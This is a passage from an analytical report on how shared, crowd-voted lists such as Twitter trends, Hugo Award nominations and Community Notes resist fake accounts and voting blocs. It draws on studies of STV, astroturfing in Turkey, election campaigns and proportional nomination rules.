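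Under the default settings in Tournesol's *trust propagation* documentation, Solidago gives accounts trusted from the start a trust score of 0.8. Trust shrinks by a fifth when it passes to someone else, so each of these accounts can pass on at most 0.64, however many people it vouches for. Solidago also adds five vouches for nobody to every user's count, so if one of these accounts vouches for only one person, it passes on a sixth of the 0.64, or about 0.11.

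Solidago uses trust to set each contributor's voting weight. It turns their video comparisons into scores, puts the scores on a common scale with an adapted form of Mehestan, and combines them. If Solidago limited the 1,000 fake accounts in the example to a combined weight of 20, while the 100 genuine users kept full weight, the fake accounts would raise the video's score only from −0.1 to −0.08.

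A newcomer with an ordinary email address and nobody to vouch for them has little influence, however good their judgement. A patient attacker can collect addresses at trusted domains or persuade trusted users to vouch for fake accounts. An attacker who took over trusted accounts would gain both their influence and their power to vouch.

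## Simulated elections on Twitter and news-reading data

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their proposal on recorded data from two websites. Their Twitter sample ran from February to July 2017 and contained more than 230 million posts by about 15 million users. They simulated an election for every 15 minutes of July, almost 3,000 in all. The candidates in each round were the 1,000 hashtags whose use had risen most since the previous round.

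The other dataset, from the Norwegian newspaper Adresseavisen, recorded how long each of 3.1 million readers spent on each story. The elections covered February and March 2017, and the candidates in each daily round were the 1,000 stories that the most readers had clicked on.

In each round, weighted voting and one version of plurality voting chose lists from the votes of active users. STV and a second version of plurality used inferred rankings, which also covered silent users. For Twitter, Chakraborty and colleagues also looked at the hashtags the site itself had listed. Twitter limits how much data outsiders can request, so they inferred rankings for a random 2% of the 15 million users, about 300,000 people, and the two rules that used rankings counted only those people.

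### Inferring what silent users want

Twitter users can sort accounts into named lists. If many people put an account on lists called "football", its owner is probably a football expert, and earlier researchers had identified thousands of experts in this way. Chakraborty and colleagues used them to compute each ranking in four steps:

1. A user's interests come from the experts they follow. Someone who follows six football experts and two cooks might count as 75% interested in football and 25% in cooking.
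2. A hashtag's topics come from the experts who post it, with extra weight for topics that few other hashtags share.
3. Two topics count as related if many of the same people are experts in both.
4. Multiplying these figures together gives every user a score for every hashtag, and the scores put the hashtags in order. Any hashtag that the user posted during the round moves to the top.

These are the rankings that had an average correlation of 0.702 with those of the ten volunteers.

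For the newspaper, the researchers divided the time a reader spent on a story by the average for that story, so that long articles had no advantage. They gave the top fifth of the results a rating of 5, the next fifth a 4, and so on. To predict ratings for unread stories, they used matrix factorisation, which describes each reader and each story by a short list of numbers. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives the predicted rating. For example, if a reader has the numbers 2 and 0.5 and a story has 2 and 1, the prediction is 4.5. The program adjusts the numbers until its predictions fit the known ratings as closely as possible.

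The root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake, was 0.87 points. If each rating from 1 to 5 is equally common, guessing 3 every time would give an error of 1.41, so the predictions were informative. Chakraborty and colleagues don't say whether they withheld the test ratings during training. If the program learned from those ratings, 0.87 understates the method's error. Time spent reading is also an uncertain sign of approval, since people may read a story closely because it annoys them.

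### What each rule selected

Chakraborty and colleagues counted a user as satisfied if the list included at least one of the user's ten highest-ranked hashtags. They counted a user as disliking a hashtag if it was in the bottom tenth of the user's ranking. The last row of the table gives the expected results for ten hashtags drawn at random from the 1,000 candidates.

| Rule | Satisfied users | Average share of users who disliked a listed hashtag |
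|---|---|---|
| Weighted voting, active users | Under 50% | 25% |
| Plurality, active users | Under 50% | About 5% |
| Twitter's own trends | Under 50% | About 5% |
| Plurality, inferred rankings | Over 70% | Almost none |
| STV, inferred rankings | Over 70% | Almost none |
| Random draw | About 10% | 10% |

Weighted voting therefore picked hashtags that were more widely disliked than randomly chosen ones would have been. Results were similar on the newspaper data, with weighted voting again at 25% and STV below 5%.

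Some hashtags won under weighted or plurality voting among active users even though they ranked in the bottom tenth for more than 90% of users. Chakraborty and colleagues name six, including #IslamIsTheProblem, #InternationalEscorts and #IdiotTrump, and attribute these wins to small, very active groups. Neither rule that used inferred rankings selected any such hashtag.

These comparisons favour the two rules that used inferred rankings, because Chakraborty and colleagues judged the lists against the same rankings those rules used to choose theirs. Twitter's own lists may have had a further disadvantage, since about 60% of the topics it listed that month were phrases, which the study left out.

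"Disliked" may also be the wrong word, because a hashtag can end up at the bottom of most rankings when the method has no topic data for it. A hashtag that no expert has posted has no topics, so it scores zero for everyone who hasn't posted it themselves. This would keep out an extremist slogan that experts avoid, but it could also keep out a new protest movement's hashtag.

Chakraborty and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't depend on the inferred rankings. They measured how far the people posting each selected hashtag differed from American Twitter users as a whole in gender, race and age. The difference was smallest for the hashtags that STV chose. Under almost every rule, women were under-represented among the posters for more than 40% of the selected hashtags and men for only about 15%, but under STV the two figures were nearly equal. This is better evidence that inferred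 rankings can stop a narrow group from dominating a list, although a demographically varied group can still be coordinated.

### How much of the improvement came from STV

Plurality with inferred rankings did about as well as STV on both measures in the table, and it also avoided the extremist and spam hashtags. Of all the hashtags that either rule chose over the whole month, 50% were chosen by both. If each rule chose the same number of distinct hashtags, two thirds of each rule's choices were shared with the other.

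Most of the gain over ordinary plurality therefore came from counting silent users, and transferring votes added little. Limiting each active user to one vote had already cut the average share of users who disliked a selected hashtag from 25% to about 5%.

Posts had almost no direct effect on the lists that used inferred rankings. In an average round, only about 156 of the 300,000 sampled users would have cast a vote. The rest of the rankings came entirely from the experts people followed. A small group that constantly posted a hashtag could therefore add only a few first choices to the count, whichever rule the site used.

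### Resistance to fake accounts

Chakraborty and colleagues argued that STV would resist bots, but they didn't add any to their elections. They could have created accounts that all ranked one unpopular hashtag first, rerun each voting rule and counted how many accounts it took to get the hashtag listed.

Under STV, if all 300,000 sampled users rank the hashtag last, the earlier proof shows that an attacker needs more than 30,000 new accounts in the count to be certain of a place. Under plurality, the number depends on how users' first choices were distributed, which Chakraborty and colleagues don't report. If they were spread evenly over the 1,000 candidates, each would have 300 votes, and 301 fake accounts would win a place. The real number was probably higher, because lists of ten hashtags could hardly satisfy over 70% of users unless many users favoured the same ones. Even so, two rules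 that produced similar lists in July 2017 could differ greatly in how many fake accounts it takes to defeat them.

A random sample of users contains roughly the same proportion of fake accounts as the whole site, so sampling doesn't help an attacker much, but it does weaken STV's guarantee to genuine groups. Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, proves that no number of randomly sampled ballots can ensure, with high probability, that every group just over the Droop quota gets its place, because a sample can't reliably show whether a group is slightly above or slightly below the quota. With 300,000 ballots and ten places, chance typically moves the count for a group near the quota by about 160 votes, equivalent to about 8,000 of the 15 million users. That is small beside a quota of more than a million, but it could decide a close contest for the last place.

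### Attacks on inferred rankings

An attacker might even meet the quota by exploiting the influence of experts, the weakness described earlier. Suppose 30,000 of the 300,000 sampled users follow mainly football experts, and the attacker's hashtag becomes the highest-scoring one on football. If the site ranks it first for all 30,000 users, STV has to list it, because the quota is 27,273. An item is sure of a place if it gets one in eleven first choices, but an attacker may need far fewer accounts than that to produce them.

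Instead of influencing real experts, the attacker could try to use a network of fake accounts to make one of them look like an expert, because the method identifies experts from the lists that users create. Genuine users would still have to follow that account before it affected their rankings. Chakraborty and colleagues don't report how many experts must post a hashtag before its position changes, so we don't know how difficult such an attack would be.

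Fake readers can also cause matrix factorisation to mispredict what genuine readers want. If a fake reader behaves like many genuine ones but also spends a long time on the attacker's story, the program may predict that those readers would like it too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* how to construct false data for two common forms of the method while imitating normal behaviour. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the system, which is pessimistic but useful for finding its weak points.

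Defences against such attacks are only partly effective. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) tested three defences using film ratings. They reduced the effect of the stronger of two attacks by 23% to 35% on one recommender system and by 6% to 17% on another. These systems made personal recommendations, so the figures don't show how often false data would change a list that everyone shares.

A site could instead ask people what they think. On Polis, a discussion platform, most participants vote on only a small fraction of one another's comments. In a Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing rules, participants voted on an average of about 11 of the 197 comments. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that uses earlier votes to decide which comments to show the next participant. It proves that the method can find a representative list of comments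 even if each person votes on only a few. If the site must choose in advance which comments to show each participant, the number of participants it needs can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments.

A site that asks users directly doesn't have to guess their opinions from the people they follow. However, early voters influence which comments later voters see, so fake accounts that arrive first might keep a promising comment from reaching many genuine users. Halpern and colleagues avoid this risk only by fixing the questions in advance, which is impractical.

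### Proportional lists of comments

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) later applied similar ideas to comment sections. It starts with a site that lists K comments chosen by some score, such as the number of users who approve of each comment, and adds a requirement called justified representation. If at least n/K of the n users approve of the same comment, at least one of those users must approve of something on the list.

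They tested this on discussions of campus protests on Remesh, a platform where people answer questions and vote on one another's answers. The data covered two sessions of about 300 people and ten questions in all, and each list had eight places. When the score was the number of approvals, 18% of participants approved of nothing on the list chosen without the requirement. The requirement reduced that to 5%, and the list without it had a total score only 1.05 times as high. When the score rewarded approval from the political left, centre and right, the requirement reduced the share from 15% to 4%.

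The requirement also protects organised groups. In a session with 300 genuine participants, 43 fake accounts would make up more than an eighth of the 343 voters. If they all approved of the same comment and nothing else, the site would have to list that comment.

The requirement doesn't guarantee representation to a smaller bloc, but it doesn't prevent it either. For every question, one or two comments were enough to represent all the qualifying groups, leaving at least six places for the highest-scoring comments. If the score is the number of approvals, fake accounts can still help a comment win one of those places.

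Revel and colleagues also tried scoring comments only by their text, with software that looks for qualities such as compassion and reasoning. Fake votes can't change these scores, but an attacker can write comments that the software will score highly. Lists ranked by these scores already met the requirement for all ten questions and left only 4% of participants unrepresented. The result is somewhat uncertain because Remesh had inferred most of the approvals. Revel and colleagues suspect that its predictions may favour longer comments, which the software also tends to score highly. They reordered old comments without showing the new lists to users, and call for live tests before anyone adopts the method.

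Micha and Kizilkaya prove that there is always an ordering in which the first item, the first two, the first three and so on each meet a similar requirement. For the first r places, they treat each voter as approving of their top r items. A group needs half the voters to have a claim on the first two places, but only a tenth to have a claim on the first ten. This limits what a small bloc can demand near the top of the list, but the bloc's items can still get there with other people's votes.

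### Simulated users

Recorded data can't show how users would respond to an attack that never happened, so some researchers simulate them with language models. *TrendSim* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2024) gave 1,000 simulated users profiles based on real people's posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. These users read, liked and commented on ten trending topics, while other simulated accounts posted rumours, insults or comments meant to turn people against society.

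TrendSim simulates trend hijacking. Each topic is already trending when the attackers arrive, and users do not vote on whether it belongs on the trending list. After each action, the language model estimates how positive the simulated user feels and how much they trust society, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Attackers' share of participants | Average emotion | Average trust in society |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | 0.681 |
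| 10% | 0.614 | 0.643 |
| 30% | 0.617 | 0.647 |
| 50% | 0.610 | 0.635 |
| 50%, with harmful comments filtered | 0.620 | 0.650 |

Most of the harm was already present when attackers made up 10% of participants. If real users react the same way, a small group can do considerable damage once a topic is on the list, whatever threshold the topic had to meet. A language model that filtered out harmful comments recovered about a quarter of the lost positivity and a third of the lost trust. On topics that were negative from the start, both scores were slightly lower with the filter.

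These results are suggestive at best. Zhang and colleagues asked other language models whether the simulated users behaved consistently with their profiles, and compared the scores with those of one undergraduate who played the same roles. They didn't check whether real Weibo users reacted to hostile comments the way the simulated users did. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 such simulations and found that many other researchers also judged only whether the behaviour seemed believable.

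When researchers do compare simulated users with people, the direction of an effect is often right but its size can be wrong. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit in which an initial like or dislike influenced later voters more strongly than it does among people. A test of fake votes with those simulated users would overestimate how many genuine votes the fake ones attract.

Simulations may also exaggerate the effect of position on a page. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, showed 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real posts. Moving two added news stories from random positions to the top of the feed made the simulated users interact with news about seven times as often. In the experiment with 204 Americans described earlier, the top article drew only 1.8 times as many clicks as it would have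 if clicks had been spread evenly. Some of that gap is expected, because a story is harder to find in a feed of 40 posts than in a list of ten. The researchers checked the effect of adding news against a study of real people, but they did not check the effect of position.

Simulated users also tend to be too alike, according to research summarised in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026). STV protects best against an unpopular item when genuine users agree on what they prefer to it, so a simulated electorate with too little disagreement could make STV look safer than it would be on a real site.

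Simulation is more useful for finding weaknesses. Researchers could have simulated attackers try different tactics against STV, including attempts to influence inferred rankings, and then check any successful tactic against real data. Finding no successful tactic would be weak evidence of safety, because real attackers may have better ideas and far more accounts. Large simulations are also difficult to run, since TrendSim took about 16 hours to simulate one topic with 1,000 users.

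## Observation of real lists: fake trends, hijacked trends and bloc nominations

In July 2017, most Twitter trends needed support from less than 0.001% of users. In the data of Chakraborty and colleagues, about 7,800 people voted in an average round. If each had used a single hashtag once, the average hashtag would have had fewer than three supporters. Only 35% did so, while the rest used several hashtags or repeated one.

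Records from the Norwegian newspaper Adresseavisen, which unlike the Twitter data are not a 1% sample, show wider participation. On a typical day, 4.54% of its readers opened a story, and about 2,000 stories were candidates for the most-read list. That is about 70 readers per story on average, even if each reader opened only one. Reading takes less effort than posting, and people have more time to take part in a day than in fifteen minutes.

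### Fake trends in Turkey

Attackers in Turkey have exploited how easy it is to enter such a list. For *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2021) signed up a decoy account for a scheme that promised free followers in exchange for login details. Over the next six months, the scheme's operators posted from the account 563 times and quickly deleted the posts. Each post combined a slogan that was about to trend with random dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel".

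The researchers looked for the same pattern in an archive of 1% of all Twitter posts, which also recorded deletions. They labelled several thousand Turkish trends by hand and used them to build a simple test. A trend counted as fake if the archive held at least four of these nonsense posts about it, equivalent to roughly 400 on the whole site, and more than 45% of them had been deleted. Compared with the hand labels, the test raised no false alarms and missed about 1% of the fakes.

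It found 19,485 different fake trends between June 2015 and September 2019, and 108,682 accounts that had promoted them. In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up an average of 47.5% of Turkey's daily top five and 19.7% of the worldwide top ten. Istanbul was rerunning its mayoral election that June, so demand for fake trends may have been unusually high. Over the full four years, they made up 6.6% of Turkey's top 50. All these figures are minimums, because a 1% sample misses some attacks.

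The attacks usually created trends rather than boosting topics that people were already discussing. In 90.6% of cases, at least half of the posts about a topic before it reached the list later disappeared. Fake trends typically reached the list about five minutes after the posts appeared, compared with 63 minutes for other trends. They also tended to appear at night, when fewer genuine topics were competing, although Elmas and colleagues suggest that attackers may have chosen that time because they expected a more receptive audience.

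Elmas and colleagues estimate that 94.8% of attacks succeeded. They compared the attacked hashtags that trended with 1,085 that didn't. An attack with too few accounts to leave four posts in the sample would not appear in either group, so the estimate applies to fairly large attacks and overstates how often attacks succeed in general.

A limit of one vote per account would not have stopped these attacks, because each account posted the slogan only once per attack. A ban on new accounts would not have been enough either, because 486 of the 1,031 attacking accounts still active in March 2019 looked like the accounts of real people, with original posts and conversations. Elmas and colleagues suspect that attackers had taken over most of these 486 accounts, and 13 of the owners confirmed that theirs had been.

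The customers had varied aims. Of the 6,566 fake trends in 2019, 2,131 were advertisements, mostly for betting websites. Another 1,219 were appeals to the government, such as requests for jobs for food engineers, and 802 were political. One network of accounts promoted 80 slogans for the main opposition party and 80 for the governing party, which suggests that its operators sold places to anyone.

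Some fake trends later attracted real users. In September 2018, attackers pushed a hashtag meaning "Syrians Get Out" onto the list, where it drew wide and mostly negative attention. Several academic studies later treated it as a spontaneous expression of public opinion. A hashtag advertising a café drew no response except from the attacking accounts. If a site rechecked support after listing an item, it would remove the café's hashtag but might keep the one about Syrians, since posts condemning a hashtag also count as votes for it.

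### Why deleted posts still counted

In 70.6% of the cases that Elmas and colleagues timed, the attackers had deleted all their posts before the topic reached the list. Twitter counted each post when it appeared and did not subtract it if it was later deleted.

A higher threshold would not fix this mistake. Suppose the invented site requires 400 supporters and updates its list at 3 a.m. An attacker posts a hashtag from 500 accounts at 2:55 and deletes every post by 2:59. The site still counts 500 supporters. If it raises the threshold to 600, the attacker needs 100 more accounts. If it instead counts only posts that still exist at 3 a.m., it counts none of the attacker's accounts, whatever the threshold.

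Attackers could respond by leaving their posts up, but they would lose several advantages. The owners of hijacked accounts would be more likely to notice, and other users could report the posts as spam. Deletion also removed the attackers' nonsense from the fake trend's page, so a customer's advertisement could be the first thing users saw when they clicked on the trend.

Elmas and colleagues suggest subtracting deleted posts from a topic's count, or penalising the topic heavily for each one. A penalty would give opponents a new way to suppress a popular hashtag, by posting it from many accounts and then deleting the posts. Subtracting deleted posts without a further penalty avoids this problem.

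### Purges and replacements

The attacks continued after the researchers first reported them to Twitter in July 2019. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) extended the records to 2022 and identified about 212,000 attacking accounts. Twitter repeatedly disabled thousands of them at a time, but the attackers soon brought in others.

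| Period | Average share of fake trends in Turkey's daily top five |
|---|---|
| June to September 2019 | 47% |
| May 2020 | 25% |
| November 2020 | 11% |
| January to November 2021 | 30% |
| March 2022 | 10% |
| November 2022 | 20% |

The fall after November 2021 followed a purge in which more than 10,000 accounts stopped attacking. The fall during 2020 is harder to explain. Twitter may have been blocking attacks before they succeeded, or customers may have lost interest during the pandemic. In early April 2023, a month before Turkey's general election, the daily share ranged from 9% to 35%.

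The replacements were often old accounts. Among those that still existed in February 2023, 65% had joined their first attack more than a year after they were created, and only 14% within three months. Attackers may have kept accounts in reserve or bought them from someone who did. A minimum age for voting accounts would have delayed newcomers without stopping most of these attacks. Heavy use didn't increase the risk of removal. About 40% of accounts were gone, whether Elmas had seen them in one attack or in more than 20.

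These numbers allow a rough comparison with the 2018 claim. Turkey had about 11.8 million active Twitter users, and an eleventh of them is almost 1.1 million. All the attacking accounts that Elmas found over seven years would be only a fifth of that. In February 2023, about 200 accounts put a slogan about Elon Musk at the top of the Turkish list and in eighth place worldwide. If STV had counted every user, and everyone else had ranked the slogan last, those accounts could not have put it on the list.

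STV among active voters would have been a much smaller obstacle. If Turks had taken part at the same rate as the American sample, a round would have had about 6,100 voters, and just over 610 new accounts would have guaranteed a place. The true numbers would be higher, because the sample missed many voters.

### Trending lists in 2025 and 2026

YouTube removed its main shared list, the Trending page, in July 2025. Android Authority's *YouTube is killing its Trending page a decade after its debut* (2025) gives the date as 21 July, while Goncalves and Ng's *Global YouTube Trending Dataset (2022–2025)* gives 1 July. According to Social Media Today, YouTube said a single list no longer suited an audience divided into many fan communities with their own trends. It now offers category charts and relies on personal recommendations for the rest.

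A threshold can protect a shared list only if the site still has one. X has relaunched a Global Trends list, according to Social Media Today's *Wanna' know who's still using X, and what they're discussing the most*, but TechIssuesToday found that a test had replaced the usual list of trends with a few headline stories for some users.

Coordinated accounts remain active on X. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) studied Chinese-language accounts that operated on the Japanese part of the network in 2024 and 2025. Most of their posts asked for money or repeated meaningless strings of text, and 55% of their mentions were of one another. The study didn't measure whether the accounts reached a trending list, so it doesn't extend Elmas's figures.

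Outsiders also have fewer ways to find such accounts. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, examined 43 operations that Twitter had shut down between 2018 and 2021. Detection of coordinated accounts improved modestly but consistently when they knew which app had sent each post. X no longer provides this information.

The most serious recent accusations concern TikTok and Romania's presidential election. Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, unexpectedly won the first round on 24 November 2024, and the Constitutional Court annulled the result on 6 December. RFE/RL reported that declassified intelligence documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. VIGINUM (2025), the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, called the activity a sophisticated campaign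 to manipulate TikTok's algorithm.

It is unclear how much the accounts achieved. According to the documents, videos with Georgescu's campaign hashtags reached ninth place in a worldwide ranking of trending content. But Agerpres (2024) reports that the rise ran from 13 to 26 November and that the surge to hundreds of millions of views came after the 25th. Some of the success therefore came after the vote and may have resulted from it. The documents also report that nobody had identified artificial amplification on TikTok before 24 November.

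Estimates of the TikTok campaign's size count different things. TikTok reported removing more than 27,000 fake accounts that had commented on the elections, according to BBC's *The TikTokers accused of triggering an election scandal*, and it is not known who created them. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, notes that TikTok had earlier announced removing a pro-Georgescu network with only 78 accounts and 1,781 followers. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025) argues that the documents contain no suggestion of foreign funding and that the concrete evidence available on election day amounted to little more than 100 paid influencers. VSquare, an investigative news site, found no strong reason to believe that the TikTok campaign alone decided the first round.

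The fake commenters mentioned Georgescu under unrelated videos, which experts told the BBC was a way to make his name trend. If a site counts such comments as support, 25,000 accounts could pass many fixed thresholds. But TikTok mainly shows each user a personal feed, so a threshold for a shared list would have covered only a small part of the campaign. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reported that the European Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence by October 2026. The Commission has preliminarily found TikTok's feed in breach of European law, but that finding concerns how the feed draws users into "rabbit holes", according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*.

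In the five weeks before Romania's rerun election in May 2025, Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* identified 323 accounts that impersonated candidates or parties.

### Should a threshold stop organised volunteers?

The campaigns that Jakesch and colleagues traced in India used real people's accounts, with their consent. One began at 9 a.m. on 19 March 2019 with a hashtag praising Narendra Modi. By 9:05, 68 people had posted almost 500 prewritten messages. By 9:30, the hashtag had 4,800 posts and was trending across India, and it stayed on the trending list for eight hours. Over the day, 416 people posted the prewritten messages.

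Most of the 75 campaigns reached the list after collecting about 5,000 posts in half an hour, including reposts and messages from people who joined in without the script. Other media outlets picked up 32 of the campaigns. To estimate how common the practice was, Jakesch and colleagues looked for hashtags with many identical posts. Ordinary hashtags about Indian cities almost never had more than 20% repeated text, while all 75 campaigns did. They found between 624 and 1,131 probable campaigns, depending on how strict they made the test.

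It is debatable whether this is manipulation. Twitter's rules at the time allowed users to coordinate in support of a cause but not to amplify it artificially. When Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign paid people in the United States to post its messages, Twitter suspended their accounts. The Indian volunteers were unpaid and appeared to believe what they posted. But the BJP's official app offered the prewritten messages for 42 of the 75 campaigns, and the 3% of participants who joined more than five campaigns produced 21% of the prewritten posts. Many of the most active participants worked in the party's social media operation or held office.

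Bot-detection software alone can't establish whether a trend is fake. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) cites studies that found little or no correlation between coordination and automation, and notes that fan communities also coordinate.

A threshold depends only on the number of supporters, regardless of whether they are sincere or who organised them. That seems right for a list meant to show what is popular. The problem with the Modi hashtag was that the list presented a message from 416 people, about 0.0012% of India's 34 million Twitter users, as a national trend. This would have been just as misleading if they had acted independently. If three million people support a hashtag, there is little reason to exclude it because a party asked them to post it, and a proportional rule would guarantee such a large bloc a place anyway.

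Counting silent users might even have helped the BJP. The party won the election by a landslide, and an inferred ranking could have placed the hashtag high for many supporters who never posted it. The list would then have reflected the party's real popularity, though it would still have carried a slogan the party had written.

However, a threshold high enough to stop 416 volunteers would also stop most other small groups. In the American data, most trends had support from less than 0.001% of users, so even a threshold of 0.0012% would have removed them. A site that wants to show new or local topics would have to accept some organised campaigns or list those topics separately.

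### Trend hijacking

Lee and colleagues measured how often spammers exploit topics that have already earned a place on Twitter's trends list. They checked the list every five minutes between September and November 2011 and collected more than 19 million messages on 354 topics. In the 101 topics with the most messages, 3.7% of messages were spam, sent by about 1.5% of accounts. The share was much higher in some topics, reaching 12.2% in one about the doctor Conrad Murray.

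A message counted as spam if Twitter had later suspended the account that posted it. Two people read 200 messages from suspended accounts and 200 from other accounts, and judged 187 of the first group and one of the second to be spam. Correcting for both kinds of error would raise the overall share of spam only slightly, to about 4%, but the correction is uncertain because it relies on a single missed message.

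Even when spam is a small share of the messages, it can take up much of what users see. Three of the six newest messages for the trending topic "Glen Rice" were spam, all with the same link. Lee and colleagues simulated this effect and measured it with a score that gives more weight to spam near the top of the page. A score of 0.2 corresponds to about three spam messages on a page of ten. When the simulated site showed the newest messages first, the score passed 0.2 with less than 1% of users being spammers. When it showed the most repeated messages first, the score passed 0.2 at about 2%.

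Ranking a topic's messages by how often they are repeated creates another crowd-voted list within the topic. A lone spammer has difficulty getting a message to the top, but a group can do it by posting the same few messages. A support threshold for the topic would not help, but one for individual messages could, for example by requiring many different accounts to post or share a message before the site features it.

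A stricter threshold for topics might even make hijacking more attractive. With fewer topics on the list, each would probably draw more readers, and spammers could still use the list to find those readers. Hijackers may want to disrupt the discussion rather than advertise. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) cites a case in which coordinated accounts flooded a hashtag with unrelated content.

The remedy is to check messages after a topic becomes popular. Lee and colleagues trained software on the first messages about each topic and used it to filter later ones. It was 98% accurate, but about 96% of messages are legitimate to begin with, so the reduction of up to 73% in the spam score is better evidence that it worked. A simpler filter based on fixed rules also worked well at first but failed once the simulated spammers adapted.

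### Slates at the Hugo Awards

The Hugo Awards for science fiction are a rare case in which voters changed a rule because a bloc had exploited it. Only people who have paid for membership of the World Science Fiction Convention can nominate. Until 2016, each could name up to five works in a category, and the five with the most nominations became finalists. Members then chose the winner in a separate vote.

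In 2015, two overlapping groups, the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies, published slates, which were lists of works they asked their followers to nominate. Quinn and Schneier report in *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* (2016) that works from these slates initially took all five places in seven of the 17 categories. In six more, every eligible slate work got a place, and other works got in only because the slates had named fewer than five. In the remaining four categories combined, only five works from outside the slates became finalists.

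Slate voters were a minority. In the novelette category, about 300 of the 1,044 nominators chose mostly slate works. The rest outnumbered them but spread their nominations so widely that only about 180 (24%) named any of the five most popular works outside the slates.

Quinn and Schneier considered STV, but nobody can read and rank everything published in a year. Their rule, known as E Pluribus Hugo, therefore kept the old ballot and changed the count:

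1. Each ballot has one point, which it divides equally among the works it names that are still in the running.
2. The two works with the fewest points face elimination, and the one that appears on fewer ballots drops out.
3. The points are divided again, and the count continues until the right number of finalists remains.

In an invented example, 100 people nominate works for three places. A bloc of 30 supports A, B and C. Twenty-eight of them name all three, one names only A and B, and one names only A. The other 70 voters name one work each.

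| Work | Nominations | Points at the start | After C drops out | After B drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10.8 | 15.5 | 30 |
| B | 29 | 9.8 | 14.5 | – |
| C | 28 | 9.3 | – | – |
| D | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| E | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| F | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Under the old rule, A, B and C would take all three places. Under the new one, the bloc's works compete with each other for the same points. C and B drop out, then F, leaving A, D and E as the finalists.

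The rule works less well when the other voters spread their nominations across many works. If those 70 people had divided their nominations among 12 works, with at most seven for each, every slate work would have started with more points than any rival. The rule would have eliminated all 12, and the bloc's works would have filled the list. STV with full rankings would avoid this, but in the Hugo system a ballot's point can move only to other works that the voter nominated.

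### What the new rule changed

Quinn and Schneier recounted the 2015 ballots under the new rule. Slate works would have lost one place in each of six categories and two in each of two others, and every category would have had at least one finalist from outside the slates. In the novelette category, the slates would still have taken four of the five places. Winning another place from them would have taken about 200 more ordinary nominators. Schneier concedes in *Analyzing EPH* that the improvement "doesn't seem like very much".

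They also added invented blocs of different sizes to the 2014 ballots, which were cast before the slates became powerful. One kind of bloc voted identically, and the other copied the less disciplined behaviour of the 2015 slate voters. The table shows the share of all voters that each kind needed to win a given number of places reliably.

| Places out of five | Perfect bloc, old rule | Perfect bloc, new rule | 2015-style bloc, old rule | 2015-style bloc, new rule |
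|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5% | 26% | 14% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 17% | 38% |
| 5 | 19% | 54% | 39% | 69.5% |

The new rule roughly doubled or tripled the bloc size needed. A bloc could still win more than its proportional share, since 26% of voters could take 60% of the places. Quinn and Schneier also tested a stricter version, in which a ballot with two surviving works gives each a third of a point instead of half. Under that version, a perfect bloc needed 35% of voters to win three places, and the slates would have lost seven more places in the 2015 recount.

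A disciplined bloc could try to do better by telling each member which works to name. Quinn and Schneier prove that this can gain the bloc at most one extra place if nobody else wants its works. The bloc would also need to know precisely how everyone else was voting.

Some fans were disappointed. *Fears confirmed on failure of fix to Hugo awards* warned that there would be far more slate voters in 2016 if those who had joined the year before kept nominating. Standlee, in *Three Possible Hugo Voting Alternatives*, wrote that the new rule was not the "magic bullet" some had hoped for and proposed further changes. Members still voted for it in 2015 and 2016, and the awards first used it in 2017, according to Electowiki's *E Pluribus Hugo*. The recounts are better evidence of the rule's effect than comparing finalists from before and after 2017, because the number of slate voters could also have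 changed.

The Hugos had another defence that most crowd-voted lists lack, which is that members can choose "No Award" over all the finalists in the final vote. They did so in five categories in 2015, matching the total for the previous half century. The only slate work to win was the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*, which had plenty of support from other voters. In an account published by Lawyers, Guns & Money (2015), one of the new rule's designers presents these results as proof that the slates never had majority support. A trending list has no final vote, and an item's backers get the attention they want as soon as it appears. A site could let users vote against items before listing them, but an organised group could then use those votes to keep other people's topics off the list.

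## Tests on Community Notes: requiring support from users who usually disagree

Community Notes lets users vote against a note before the public sees it. Volunteers rate each proposed note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and the note appears under the post only if it wins support from users who usually disagree. Any number of notes can qualify. X publishes both the code and the ratings, which gives Community Notes a more detailed public record than any other rule of this kind.

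### From a share of votes to cross-group support

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, with an ordinary support threshold. A note needed three ratings and a helpfulness score of 0.5. Poynter (2021) reported that Twitter raised the threshold within weeks to five ratings and a score of 0.84, which only 126 of nearly 2,700 notes met.

Raising the approval threshold does little when raters vote along political lines. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that early contributors tended to approve of notes by political allies and reject those by opponents. If nine in ten raters belong to one camp, that camp's notes can win 90% approval without any votes from the other. X therefore replaced the simple count with a bridging rule, which requires support from users who usually disagree.

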